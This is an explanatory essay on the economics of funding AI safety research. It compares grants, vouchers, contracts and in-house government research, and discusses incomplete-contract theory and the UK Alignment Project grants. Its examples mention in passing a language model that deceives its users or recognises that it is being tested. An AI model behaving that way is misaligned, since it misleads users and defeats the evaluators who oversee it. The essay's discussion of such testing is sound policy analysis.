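# Paying for AI safety research: grants, vouchers, contracts or in-house provision

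## What is the difference between funding safety research and producing it?

AI safety research is work to find, measure or reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which tries to make a system act as its developer intends, and dangerous-capability testing, which checks whether a system could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this work is done by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Universities, non-profits and government bodies also do it, and governments have begun to fund it in sums large enough to appear in national budgets.

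After a parliament votes money for safety research, a minister still has to decide who will do the work. Britain's Budget of October 2026 combined several approaches. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that it gave an extra £120 million to the AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government. UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats* reports that the same round of announcements included £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, and that OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Only part of this pays for safety research in the strict sense. But the choice between employing researchers, contracting outside suppliers and using credits for a developer's models determines who controls the research and who loses if it fails.

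HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) defended the package partly as a way to give investors the confidence to build in Britain, which is an argument about growth. The economist's case for public money starts instead with what private companies leave undone.

### Why companies do too little safety research, and why they do some

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that its maker cannot easily keep from people who have not paid. Knowledge is often a public good. If one laboratory publishes a method for detecting deception in a language model, every rival that reads the paper can use the method for free. *Position* (2025), which proposes that developers release small open versions of their models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private actors invest less in ideas than society would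 like because others can copy them.

The problem should be worse for exploratory safety research than for marginal improvements to established techniques. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance for frontier AI, makes this distinction and gives the search for systems with formally verifiable safety guarantees as an example of exploratory work. Such work has high upfront costs and its benefits spread widely, so a company in a competitive market has little reason to be the first to do it.

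Even a company that could keep its findings secret would lack part of the incentive to do safety research, because much of the harm that the research prevents would have fallen on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that enables the creation of non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims bear the harm and the price of the product does not reflect it. Economists call such a harm an externality. Secrecy or a patent can stop rivals from copying a discovery, but a developer has no similar way to charge bystanders for the accidents it prevents.

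Inside the developer, safety research competes with other work for computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and paying customers. A chip used for safety research is not serving a customer or improving the next model. Gan's scenario assumes a starting allocation of 50 percent to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety. These shares are not measurements of any company, but the trade-off does not depend on their exact values.

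There is still a serious case against public funding, because unreliable models sell badly and developers have their own reasons to fix them. A chatbot that invents company policies costs its owner money, and a developer that fixed this problem would gain a large advantage over its competitors. For this reason, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects competition to produce considerable investment against frequent, visible faults. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that releasing risky models could also damage users' trust, which over the long run may give developers stronger reasons to invest than short-term competition suggests.

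A company can profit from investing in safety even if it bears none of the losses from accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm can add more safety training before it goes to market. Only the firms bear the losses when the chatbot goes wrong, but the provider still invests in safety because it can charge a higher fee for a safer model.

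It invests too little, however, because bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Write *s* for the provider's share, and ρ (a number between 0 and 1) for how well its training data carries over to the firms' particular tasks. Where the firms also do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply

actual investment = *s*^(1/(1−ρ)) × the investment that would maximise the industry's total profit.

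When *s* and ρ are both one half, the provider does about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry as a whole. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more, but they can't arrange this by bargaining over fees one-to-one. This shortfall doesn't count harm to outsiders, and Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

Companies sometimes manage to act together. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American operators saw that one company's failure could ruin all their reputations, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and conducts research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treats this as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. It is an imperfect model for AI because the operators acted only after the accident, and a federal regulator that could revoke licences backed their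 self-regulation.

A more awkward objection is that public money may simply replace alignment work that developers would have done anyway. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that such work makes products more useful as well as less dangerous. For example, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, both to get better summaries and to get refusals of harmful requests. Economists call the share of funded research that would not have happened without the public money additionality, and for this kind of work it could be close to zero. The paper also describes how funding could do harm, by making a system safe enough for its developer to want to release it when the risks to everyone else still outweigh the benefits.

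It is hard to say how far developers fall short. The *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged in 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and the paper infers that catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. The survey is suggestive, but it measured opinions rather than spending.

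The argument for public funding is therefore weak for research on faults that customers notice and punish, but much stronger for research on rare, severe harms to third parties and for exploratory work that any competitor could use. It also depends on the scale of funding needed. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research on AI reliability and security, calls an area tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. It argues that government is uniquely placed to fund important areas that fail this test, such as supply-chain security, because they may need large and long commitments that nobody else will make.

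### Paying for research and doing it

Funding research means paying for it, producing research means doing it, and a government can do either without the other. If companies underinvest in a kind of research, the government has a reason to pay for it, but that doesn't determine whether civil servants, professors or the companies themselves should do it.

Public finance has long distinguished paying for a service from producing it. Richard Musgrave, in *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959), held that a government can meet a public need through its budget without managing the production itself. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) approached the subject through city government. Reformers of the day wanted to replace the many overlapping cities, counties and special districts of an American metropolis with one large authority. The paper treated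 them as a system with many independent centres of decision, whose business, as Ostrom later put it in *Polycentricity*, was the "production (and provision)" of public goods. Provision here means arranging and paying for a service. A small city can provide policing by buying it from the county, without hiring any officers itself.

Ted Kolderie, an American policy analyst, used the same distinction in 1986 to clarify an argument about privatisation. People who said that a government should privatise a service might mean that it should stop paying for the service, or that it should keep paying but have somebody else do the work. A city that hires a private firm to collect rubbish still taxes its residents for the service and is still responsible for the result. If the city drops the service, each household has to find its own collector.

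(The vocabulary has a trap in it. "In-house provision" is the usual name for work that a government's own employees do, which in Ostrom's terms is production. "Funding" avoids the confusion.)

Public and private money each fund both public and private AI safety research. Developers pay their own staff to do it, and governments pay both their own researchers and outsiders. Private companies also support public researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic offered credits to Britain's biosecurity programme, and Nvidia has pledged computing power worth $50 million a year for five years to support safety research at British universities, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*.

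### Four options for the minister

A government can pay for safety research in four main ways. A grant funds research that the applicant proposes, with few enforceable demands on the result. A voucher lets a user spend public money with an approved supplier of their choice. Under a contract, the government specifies the work and pays an outside supplier to do it. With in-house provision, the government's own employees do the research.

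| | Grant | Voucher | Contract | In-house provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic? | The applicant, within the funder's theme | The user, within the scheme's rules | The government | The government's research managers |
| Who picks the researcher? | The funder, from those who apply | The user, from approved suppliers | The government, usually from competing bids | The government, by hiring |
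| What triggers payment? | The award, sometimes with progress reports | Delivery of the service to the user | Delivery of what the contract specifies | Employment; salaries fall due whatever the findings |
| Who owns the results? | Usually the researcher or the university | Whoever the user and supplier agree on | Whoever the contract names | The government |
| Who bears the risk of failure? | Mostly the funder | The government loses money and the user lacks an answer | The supplier if payment depends on results, the government if it pays for time | The government |

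These are typical arrangements, and a funder can modify any of them. Britain's Alignment Project gives grants to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, is the clearest case of in-house provision. The European Union has used a tender to contract for technical assistance with AI safety.

Vouchers are harder to illustrate because no government appears to run a true voucher scheme for AI safety research. The nearest cases are the vouchers that some governments give small businesses to buy outside expertise, and compute credits, which entitle a researcher to a certain amount of computing. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The company calls these credits grants, and like grants they leave the topic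 largely to the applicant. They resemble vouchers in giving the researcher something to spend, but because they can be spent only on Tinker, the researcher can't threaten to switch to another supplier, and that threat is supposed to make vouchers work.

### What the funder cannot see

Suppose the minister's department pays a team of researchers to find out whether a language model deceives its users, and the team reports that it found no deception. The department may not be able to tell from the report whether the model is honest or the team stopped after trying a few dozen easy questions.

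Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to serve its interests, but their aims differ and the principal sees only part of what the agent knows or does. Here the department is the principal, and it wants the truth about the model. The team, as the agent, may want the truth too, but it also has other projects to finish and may hope for future work from the company whose model it is testing.

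Part of the department's problem is hidden information, meaning what the agent knows and the principal does not. For example, the team may know from the start that its method rarely catches subtler deception. Grant applicants have the same advantage over a funding panel. Guest and colleagues warn that researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities can describe their projects as risk reduction, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether that description is right.

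Hidden action is what the agent does out of the principal's sight. A funder may not know how many scenarios a research team tried, or whether someone read the model's answers closely or a script counted keywords. If the team finds nothing, the funder has little evidence of how hard it looked.

A null result reveals little about how carefully a team tested a model. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that the model deceives its users. A careful test would catch the deception 80 percent of the time and a lazy one 10 percent of the time, and neither raises false alarms. The careful team would then report "nothing found" in 84 percent of cases and the lazy team in 98 percent. A careful null result lowers the chance that the model is deceptive from 20 percent to about 5 percent, while a lazy one lowers it only to about 18 percent. The value of the report the department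 bought therefore depends almost entirely on how careful the team was. But if the department initially saw a 50 percent chance that its team was lazy, the null result raises that chance only to about 54 percent.

The department cannot simply pay for care, because payment can depend only on what is verifiable, meaning provable to an outsider such as a court. The delivery date and the number of test questions are verifiable, but whether the team thought hard about how a clever model might mislead people is not. An expert in the department might read the report and be quite sure that the work was thin, but a judge could not tell her professional opinion from a client's excuse for not paying. If the contract rewards the number of questions instead, the team will write more questions without necessarily thinking harder about them. A bonus for each discovery of deception would reward the careful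 team more often than the lazy one, since they succeed in 16 percent and 2 percent of cases respectively, but it would also reward a team that stretched the definition of deception to claim a discovery.

Employing testers directly does not rule out careless work, since a civil servant can run a lazy test as well as a contractor can. *Privatization, Information and Incentives*, a paper on the choice between public and private supply, observes that both involve delegating a great deal of authority. It argues that the main difference is how difficult it is for the government to intervene once work has begun, which is usually easier under public ownership. Easier intervention also has a drawback, because a government's promise to leave researchers alone is less believable when it can easily interfere.

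A contract is incomplete if it does not cover every situation that matters. Research contracts are almost inevitably incomplete, since the parties would hardly need the research if they could list its possible findings in advance. Halfway through the deception test, for example, the developer may replace the model with a new version. The model may show signs of recognising that it is being tested, which would cast doubt on every honest answer it has given so far. Or the team may find a different danger that the contract does not mention, and want to drop the original plan to investigate it. The department, the team and the developer could then each want something different, and the contract will not specify who decides.

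## When does it matter who does the research?

Whoever owns the things a research team works with, such as its test questions, software and computers, normally has the right to decide anything the research contract leaves open. A department can therefore order its own team to change plans, but it must persuade a company it has hired to do so, and probably pay it more.

The choice between a company and the department's own staff matters only when the contract has gaps. A complete contract would set out what the team must do in every situation, and a court could enforce it. If the department could write one, it could offer the same terms to a company and to its own staff, and it would get the same research from both. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts from this point and adds that it holds even when the government cannot see how hard the provider works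 or how able it is. Hidden effort is a reason to expect worse research from both, so it is no reason to choose one over the other.

### Ownership fills the gaps

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart worked out why ownership matters when contracts have gaps. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls that in 1983 the two were trying to explain why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Their answer was that the buyer acquires residual control rights, meaning the right to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover.

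Hart's example is a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for its coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract cannot list them all. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it. The mine can now demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be very expensive for the plant. Economists call this hold-up. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could order the manager to dig the cleaner coal.

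A government department that builds its testing programme around one company's software is in much the same position as the power plant. When a new kind of model appears and the software needs changing, the company can ask for a lot of money.

Buying the mine also has a drawback. An independent mine manager who thinks of a better way to dig can use the idea and keep the profit. Once she is an employee, she needs her boss's permission, and the boss can demand part of the gain in return, so she has less reason to look for ideas. Hart also points out that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, since she can ask for a huge raise before she carries out the new order. This is a serious limit for research, because much of a laboratory's value lies in what a few scientists know how to do, and they can leave after a government buys it.

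### Two kinds of effort

Hart and colleagues used these ideas to compare a private contractor with a public employee. They focused mainly on prisons, but also discussed schools, hospitals, rubbish collection and weapons. Applying their model to AI safety research is therefore an extrapolation.

The government and the provider first agree on a basic service and a price. The provider then puts effort into two kinds of ideas that the contract does not mention. Effort *e* cuts costs by c(*e*) but lowers the quality of the service by an amount worth b(*e*) to the public. Effort *i* improves quality and produces a benefit q(*i*) after any extra running costs. The provider bears the cost of its own effort, which is measured in money, so one more unit of effort costs one pound.

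A prison might cut costs by hiring cheaper guards. A company that tests a model for deception could cut costs by asking fewer follow-up questions, or by reusing old test questions that may have been in the model's training data. It could also give the job to junior staff, who record a strange answer and move on when a more experienced researcher would have spent a week finding the cause. None of this would necessarily breach a contract that specifies only the test's size and deadline. Effort to improve quality could include working out how to tell whether the model has recognised that it is being tested.

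Both the government and the provider can see how good the work is, but neither can prove it to a third party such as a court, so the original payment cannot depend on quality. Once an idea exists, they can bargain over whether to use it and what to pay. In the model, they split the gain equally.

Leaving out the fixed value and cost of the basic service, the total gain to both sides is

c(*e*) − b(*e*) + q(*i*) − *e* − *i*.

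The best outcome, which economists call the first best, makes this total as large as possible. That means adding effort of each kind until one more pound's worth brings one pound of benefit. The first best therefore requires c′ − b′ = 1 and q′ = 1, where c′ is the extra saving from one more unit of effort, b′ is the extra damage and q′ is the extra improvement.

A contractor owns the asset, so it can cut costs without asking anyone. It keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage. Quality is different, because the government is the only buyer and will not pay for an improvement until the two have agreed on a price. The contractor expects to get half the value of the improvement, so it chooses its effort to maximise

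c(*e*) + ½q(*i*) − *e* − *i*,

which gives c′ = 1 and ½q′ = 1.

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change. The government weighs the damage against the saving before it agrees, so she has no reason to propose a cut that would do more harm than good. But she also has a weak bargaining position. If she refuses to cooperate, the government can give her idea to a replacement and still get part of the benefit. Hart and colleagues use λ, a number between 0 and 1, for the part that it cannot get without her. When λ is 1 she is irreplaceable, and when λ is 0 anyone could carry out her ideas. She bargains only over the part that depends on her and gets half of that, so she maximises

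(λ/2)[c(*e*) − b(*e*) + q(*i*)] − *e* − *i*.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| First best | c′ − b′ = 1 | q′ = 1 |
| Contractor | c′ = 1 | ½q′ = 1 |
| Public employee | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)q′ = 1 |

The contractor's condition for cutting costs does not contain b′ at all, and that omission drives most of the argument against contracting out.

### The five propositions

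Hart and colleagues draw five propositions from these conditions. In Proposition 1, a contractor puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality, compared with the first best. In Proposition 2, a public employee puts too little into both. She also does less than the contractor to improve quality, unless she is irreplaceable, in which case they do the same.

Neither arrangement is always better. According to Proposition 3, the contractor is better if cutting costs does little damage to quality. The contractor is also better if there are few costs to cut and the public employee is at least somewhat replaceable, because the contractor's stronger incentive to improve quality then matters more than cost cutting. According to Proposition 4, in-house provision is better if the damage from cutting costs nearly cancels the savings and either there is little room to improve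 quality or the public employee is nearly irreplaceable, so that she tries almost as hard as a contractor to improve quality.

Proposition 5 is that costs are always lower with a contractor, while quality may be higher or lower. Quality is higher if the contractor's new ideas add more to it than its cost-cutting takes away.

### An example with numbers

Some simple formulas show how the answer can change. Suppose c(*e*) = 2√*e*, so that each extra unit of effort saves less than the one before. Let b(*e*) = β*e*, where β measures how much harm the cuts do, and q(*i*) = 2*k*√*i*, where *k* measures the value of good ideas. (Hart and colleagues use β for the quality function itself.) Let λ be 0.8, which makes the public employee hard but not impossible to replace.

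The contractor then sets *e* = 1 and *i* = *k*²/4, and the total gain is 1 − β + 0.75*k*². The employee sets *e* = 1/(2.5 + β)² and *i* = 0.16*k*². Putting these into the formula for the total gain gives the following results.

| | Contractor | In-house | First best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful cuts, ordinary ideas (β = 0.9, *k* = 1) | 0.85 | 1.06 | 1.53 |
| Harmless cuts, ordinary ideas (β = 0.2, *k* = 1) | 1.55 | 1.22 | 1.83 |
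| Harmful cuts, valuable ideas (β = 0.9, *k* = 2) | 3.10 | 2.98 | 4.53 |

The first row could represent a test for deception that uses an established method. The method leaves little room for invention, but a careless tester can easily miss something. The contractor puts more than three times as much effort into cutting costs as it should. It saves 2 but lowers quality by 0.9, and its improvements are worth only 1. The public employee hardly cuts costs, which wastes some money but keeps the test sound.

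In the second row, cutting costs does little harm. This is plausible for work such as maintaining testing software or running a published benchmark many times, where a cheaper method that gives the same output is better. The contractor costs less than in-house provision and its quality is slightly higher, with a net improvement of 0.80 against 0.77 in-house.

Shortcuts do as much damage in the third row as in the first, but a good idea is worth twice as much. This row might describe a project to invent a new way of detecting deception. The contractor's better ideas roughly make up for its shortcuts, so quality is almost the same under both arrangements, and the contractor comes out slightly ahead because of its savings. With β at 0.9, the contractor does better than in-house provision when *k* is above about 1.7.

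The contractor's lead in the third row depends on how easily the public researcher can be replaced. If she is irreplaceable (λ = 1), the in-house gain in that row rises to 3.46 and beats the contractor's 3.10. If she is easier to replace (λ = 0.5), in-house provision loses even in the first row, with a gain of 0.77 against 0.85. The kind of researcher the government employs therefore matters. She is hard to replace if her method depends on her own judgement about strange answers, but has little bargaining power left once she has written a working script that anyone can run.

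The model may also make contractors look better than they are where the risk is catastrophic. Hart and colleagues assume that cutting costs never does more damage than it saves, though they note that the opposite case is easy to analyse. A testing company that skips a week's work might save a few tens of thousands of pounds and miss a danger that would cost the public far more. Setting β at 1.5, with *k* at 1 and λ back at 0.8, reduces the contractor's gain to 0.25, against 0.98 in-house.

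These figures depend on invented formulas, and nobody could measure β or *k* that precisely for a real project. But they do show that "research needs creativity, so hire outsiders" and "safety is too important to contract out" are both incomplete arguments, because each is based on only one of the two quantities.

### Do contractors really cut the wrong corners?

Hart and colleagues had little systematic evidence when they wrote. They compared reports on three prisons in Tennessee, one private and two public. Over fifteen months the private prison recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while the public ones recorded 21 and 51. But the prisons may have reported injuries differently, and the state's own evaluation rated all three very highly.

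Much better evidence comes from Stockholm, where private companies and a public provider both ran ambulances. Dispatchers were supposed to send the nearest available ambulance, whoever owned it, and patients could not choose. *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) compared patients who called from the same area of about 190 by 140 metres, so whether a private or a public crew arrived was close to random.

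The contracts set targets for response times, with fines for slow departures. The private companies were 8 percent faster to respond and 7 percent faster to reach the patient. The contracts did not cover deaths. Patients who got a private ambulance were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years (an increase of 0.42 percentage points on a base of 31 percent). Knutsson and Tyrefors estimate that this amounts to about 420 additional deaths for each year of the contracts. By their conservative estimate, the lost years of healthy life were worth a quarter of the ambulance service's total cost, far more than the companies saved.

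Their preferred explanation resembles the model's prediction about cheap guards. Private companies relied more on overtime and temporary staff and gave less training on the job. Their crews found fewer cases of heart disease and left 32 percent more patients at home. But private and public crews did not differ on conditions that are hard to misdiagnose, such as cardiac arrest. If the same pattern holds in AI testing, a contractor would be as good as a civil servant at catching a model that openly explains how to make a weapon, but worse at catching one that is subtly misleading.

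Evidence from Swedish elderly care points the other way. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) used data from 1990 to 2009 to compare municipalities that let private companies compete to run nursing homes with municipalities that did not. To allow for other local changes in health, it also compared people over 70 with people in their sixties in the same municipality. After the change, the death rate in the older group and the cost per resident each fell by 1.7 percent.

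The two results need not conflict. Bergman and colleagues measured the combined effect of private ownership and competition, while ambulance companies faced no competition for patients once they had won their contracts. Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that this lack of choice may explain why they found worse outcomes than the nursing home study did. Voucher schemes raise the question of whether users of safety research could choose well enough to have a similar effect.

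Another possibility is that Stockholm wrote bad contracts. Tyrefors leads an IFN project, *Procure Better*, that uses a change in the county's requirements to examine whether a more expert buyer can fix the problem. That question matters as much for AI testing, but it may be harder to answer there. Sweden records every death, whereas a danger that an AI tester misses may never come to light, or may appear years later in a different version of the model.

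### How well does safety research fit the model?

The contractor in the model, like a prison company, has one customer, the government. A company that invents a better test for deception could also sell it to developers, insurers or other governments. This should strengthen its incentive to improve quality, because its income wouldn't depend on what one government is willing to pay. However, some of those customers would be buying tests of their own models, and they may value reassuring results more than thorough testing.

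The model also assumes that a provider cares only about money. Many safety researchers chose their field because they worry about AI, and some non-profits exist for that reason. *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) shows that caring about a project's results can change who should own it. In the paper's example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the children, but the charity cannot make it without the government's help.

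If the government owns the school, it would use the improvement whether or not the charity contributed, so the charity pays nothing. The government foresees spending 2 to gain 1, so it does not invest. If the charity owns the school, neither can finish the project without the other, so they bargain over the total benefit of 6 and each gets 3. The government now gains 3 for a cost of 2, so it invests. Besley and Ghatak conclude that a public good should belong to the party that values it most, even if another party does all the investing.

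This is a reason for a government to let a committed non-profit own a research project that the government pays for. The argument depends on how much the owner values the result, so having "safety" in a mission statement is not enough to qualify an organisation. The conclusion also does not always hold. Halonen-Akatwijuka (2010), in *Nature of Human Capital, Technology and Ownership of Public Goods*, finds that when one party is indispensable, the best choice of owner also depends on the technology and the skills involved. A later discussion paper with the same title as Besley and Ghatak's, *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, reaches a similar result when bargaining does not go smoothly.

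A more damaging problem for the model is that a government often cannot judge the quality of safety research. Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can see how much an idea is worth, even if they cannot prove it, so the two sides can always agree on a price. But a department without its own experts may be unable to tell a real advance in detecting deception from a report that only looks impressive.

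In the numerical example, suppose the department cannot recognise improvements in quality, so it never pays for them and nobody tries to make them. The contractor's gain in the third row, where ideas were most valuable, falls from 3.10 to 0.10. Suppose too that the department cannot see the damage from cutting costs, so it approves whatever cuts its employee proposes. The in-house gain also falls, but only to about 0.50. The employee's weak incentives, which were a drawback before, now protect quality because she gains little from cuts that damage it. Contracting out inventive research therefore makes sense only if the government has people who can recognise a contractor's good ideas.

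This calculation otherwise follows the original model, including its assumption that bargaining goes smoothly. Schmitz (2023), in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered*, drops the assumption that both sides have the same information and finds that they can then fail to reach a good outcome even after the work is done. How they fail depends on who owns the asset. He also finds that ownership still matters when the government can write incentive contracts, which made ownership irrelevant in the earlier models.

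Ownership is the hardest part of the theory to apply to AI safety research. A government can own test questions, software and a computing cluster, just as it can own a prison, but it does not normally own the frontier model it wants to test. A civil servant whose manager tells her to follow up a strange result may still need the developer's permission to look inside the model, so bringing the research in-house gives the government only some of the residual control rights. However, Hart and colleagues note that the right to use an asset for a fixed period may matter more than legal title to it. On that view, guaranteed access to a model for the length of a project would give a government part of what the theory means by ownership.

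### Could a better contract do the job?

One remedy for excessive cost-cutting is to let the contractor keep less of what it saves. Hart and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the contractor's costs cannot be verified. In *The Proper Scope of Governments When Costs are Contractible*, Dalen and Moen (2003) allow the government to share those costs.

In the first row of the example, the cuts were harmful and in-house provision produced a larger total gain than contracting, 1.06 compared with 0.85. If the government reimburses about 47 percent of the contractor's costs, the contractor keeps only 53 percent of any saving, and its effort on cutting costs falls to the first-best level. The total gain from contracting then rises to about 1.28, which is more than in-house provision achieves.

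But a company that gets back half of what it spends has less reason to avoid waste. In Dalen and Moen's model, the manager can spend money on perks or use the government's project to subsidise other parts of the business. They argue that a government can watch costs more closely in an organisation it owns, and conclude that public ownership is still better where the damage to quality is important. In the example, such waste would have to cost more than about 0.21 to reverse the contractor's advantage. This is a realistic worry for an AI company, because the engineers and chips on a public safety project can easily do commercial work too, and an auditor would struggle to separate the two.

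Lindqvist (2008), in *Will Privatization Reduce Costs?*, considers paying for quality directly. A government can often measure quality only roughly, so a company that has done careful work may still get a bad score, and a company that dislikes risk will charge more to accept such a contract. Lindqvist finds that private firms are always cheaper when the government wants low quality, but may be more expensive when it wants high quality, which contradicts Proposition 5. This risk would be acute for a testing company paid for each danger it found, because even the most careful test of a safe model would find none.

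Some work is so unpredictable that no contract would help much. Hart and colleagues give foreign policy as an example. If a private company ran it, the government would have to renegotiate every time the world changed, and the company could demand more money each time. In principle, the government could auction the contract in advance for a sum that covered all those future demands, but no company could afford to pay that much. Weapons are better suited to private supply, because the government can specify how a weapon must perform and new designs are extremely valuable.

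In AI safety research, a buyer can test whether a tool detects a known type of attack at a stated rate, much as it could test a weapon. It is harder to test the work of a team that watches for new dangers and changes its plans every few weeks, which is more like the work of a foreign ministry.

### Politicians with their own interests

So far we have assumed that the government wants what is best for the public. Hart and colleagues also consider politicians who do not, and find that corruption and patronage push the decision in opposite directions.

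If a corrupt minister decides whether to use a contractor and an honest official then negotiates the terms, the minister will contract the work out even when in-house research would be better. The chosen contractor will get half the project's total gain in the negotiation, so it would pay the minister up to that amount to be chosen. A person who wanted to run a public laboratory would pay nothing for the job, because the official could replace her before she started.

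Patronage means using public money to reward supporters, and public jobs are a convenient way to do it. In *Politicians and Firms*, Shleifer and Vishny describe overstaffed public enterprises around the world. A minister who gains votes from such jobs will keep work in-house even when a contractor would do it better. The extra staff may improve the service, but at a price the public would not choose to pay. In safety research, this might mean keeping a laboratory open in a marginal constituency after its best researchers have left.

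Which danger is greater depends on the country and the field. For American prisons, Hart and colleagues thought corruption was the bigger concern, citing press reports that a prison company had lobbied politicians and made political contributions to win contracts. A similar concern is reasonable for AI contracts because they can involve large companies and few rival suppliers, though this is not evidence that anyone has behaved corruptly.

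A lazy minister may sign a poor contract, pay too much and fail to enforce the terms, which can produce the same bias as corruption. Hart and colleagues argue that contracting out makes these failures worse by locking the government into the bad arrangement. They describe a detention centre in New Jersey whose operator, ESMOR, won the contract partly by assuming low wages. It hired guards who had previously watched over goods in warehouses, gave them less training than the contract required, and told them not to share information with the government officials who worked on the site. When a riot broke out in 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service had the right to insist on better training, but it had not done all it could to enforce the contract.

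## What do research grants buy, and where do they fall short?

A grant funds a researcher's own idea and lets her make most of the decisions that follow, whereas a contract lists what the contractor must deliver. The grant funder leaves the researcher the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the agreement doesn't cover, and tries to protect itself beforehand by choosing carefully whom to fund.

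Grants make sense when nobody knows which research direction will be useful. A government cannot specify a method of detecting deception in a language model before someone has discovered it, but it may recognise a person with a good chance of finding one. When the funder is choosing whom to support, the main risk is hidden information. After the award, the main risk is hidden action, because the researcher may drift towards work that helps her career more than it helps the funder.

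### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies. It sought research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* also welcomed ideas missing from its own list of problems and suggested that applicants look at other organisations' lists.

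*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute, set out a short first stage for applications. Applicants described the project in up to 500 words, its deliverables and timetable in another 500, and its budget in 200, and listed five earlier pieces of research. The institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it.

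Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full proposal with the help of a "research sponsor" from the institute. A month of conversation can reveal things that a form does not, such as how a team responds when somebody finds a flaw in its argument. A sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal is no longer a neutral judge of it, but the final decision went to a panel independent of the sponsors. Each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria, so an idea that one disliked still had a chance with another.

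The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5 percent of applications. By then the coalition behind the grants had raised £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and grantees could also get cloud computing and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

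A loose call for proposals can fund ideas that a civil servant writing a specification for safety research would probably not have thought of. Among the winners, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model their training will produce. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, what happens when designers build an AI system to forget.

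A lack of money seems to have limited the programme more than a lack of good ideas. In November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, publicly appealed for more funders, writing that about 100 applications were very promising but the project was £13 million to £17 million short (Irving, 2025). New partners, including OpenAI, then helped to add £12 million. At the average award, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects. Irving was trying to raise money, so he had a reason to rate the applications generously, and some of the 41 that missed out may have failed the closer review.

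The UK AI Security Institute's earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded work on protecting hospitals, banks and other parts of society from AI failures. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* describes a different way of choosing what to fund. Two national funding bodies ran the review, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, and an expert panel assessed it before the institute made the final selection.

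| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800 | More than 300 |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Funded | 60 | 20 |
| Success rate | At most 7.5% | At most 6.7% |
| Size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | Up to £200,000 |

The grants in this earlier scheme were seed money. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported an initial budget of £4 million, with £8.5 million earmarked for the scheme overall. The institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, also offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, but it accepted applications on a rolling basis and promised a decision about two to three months after the first form.

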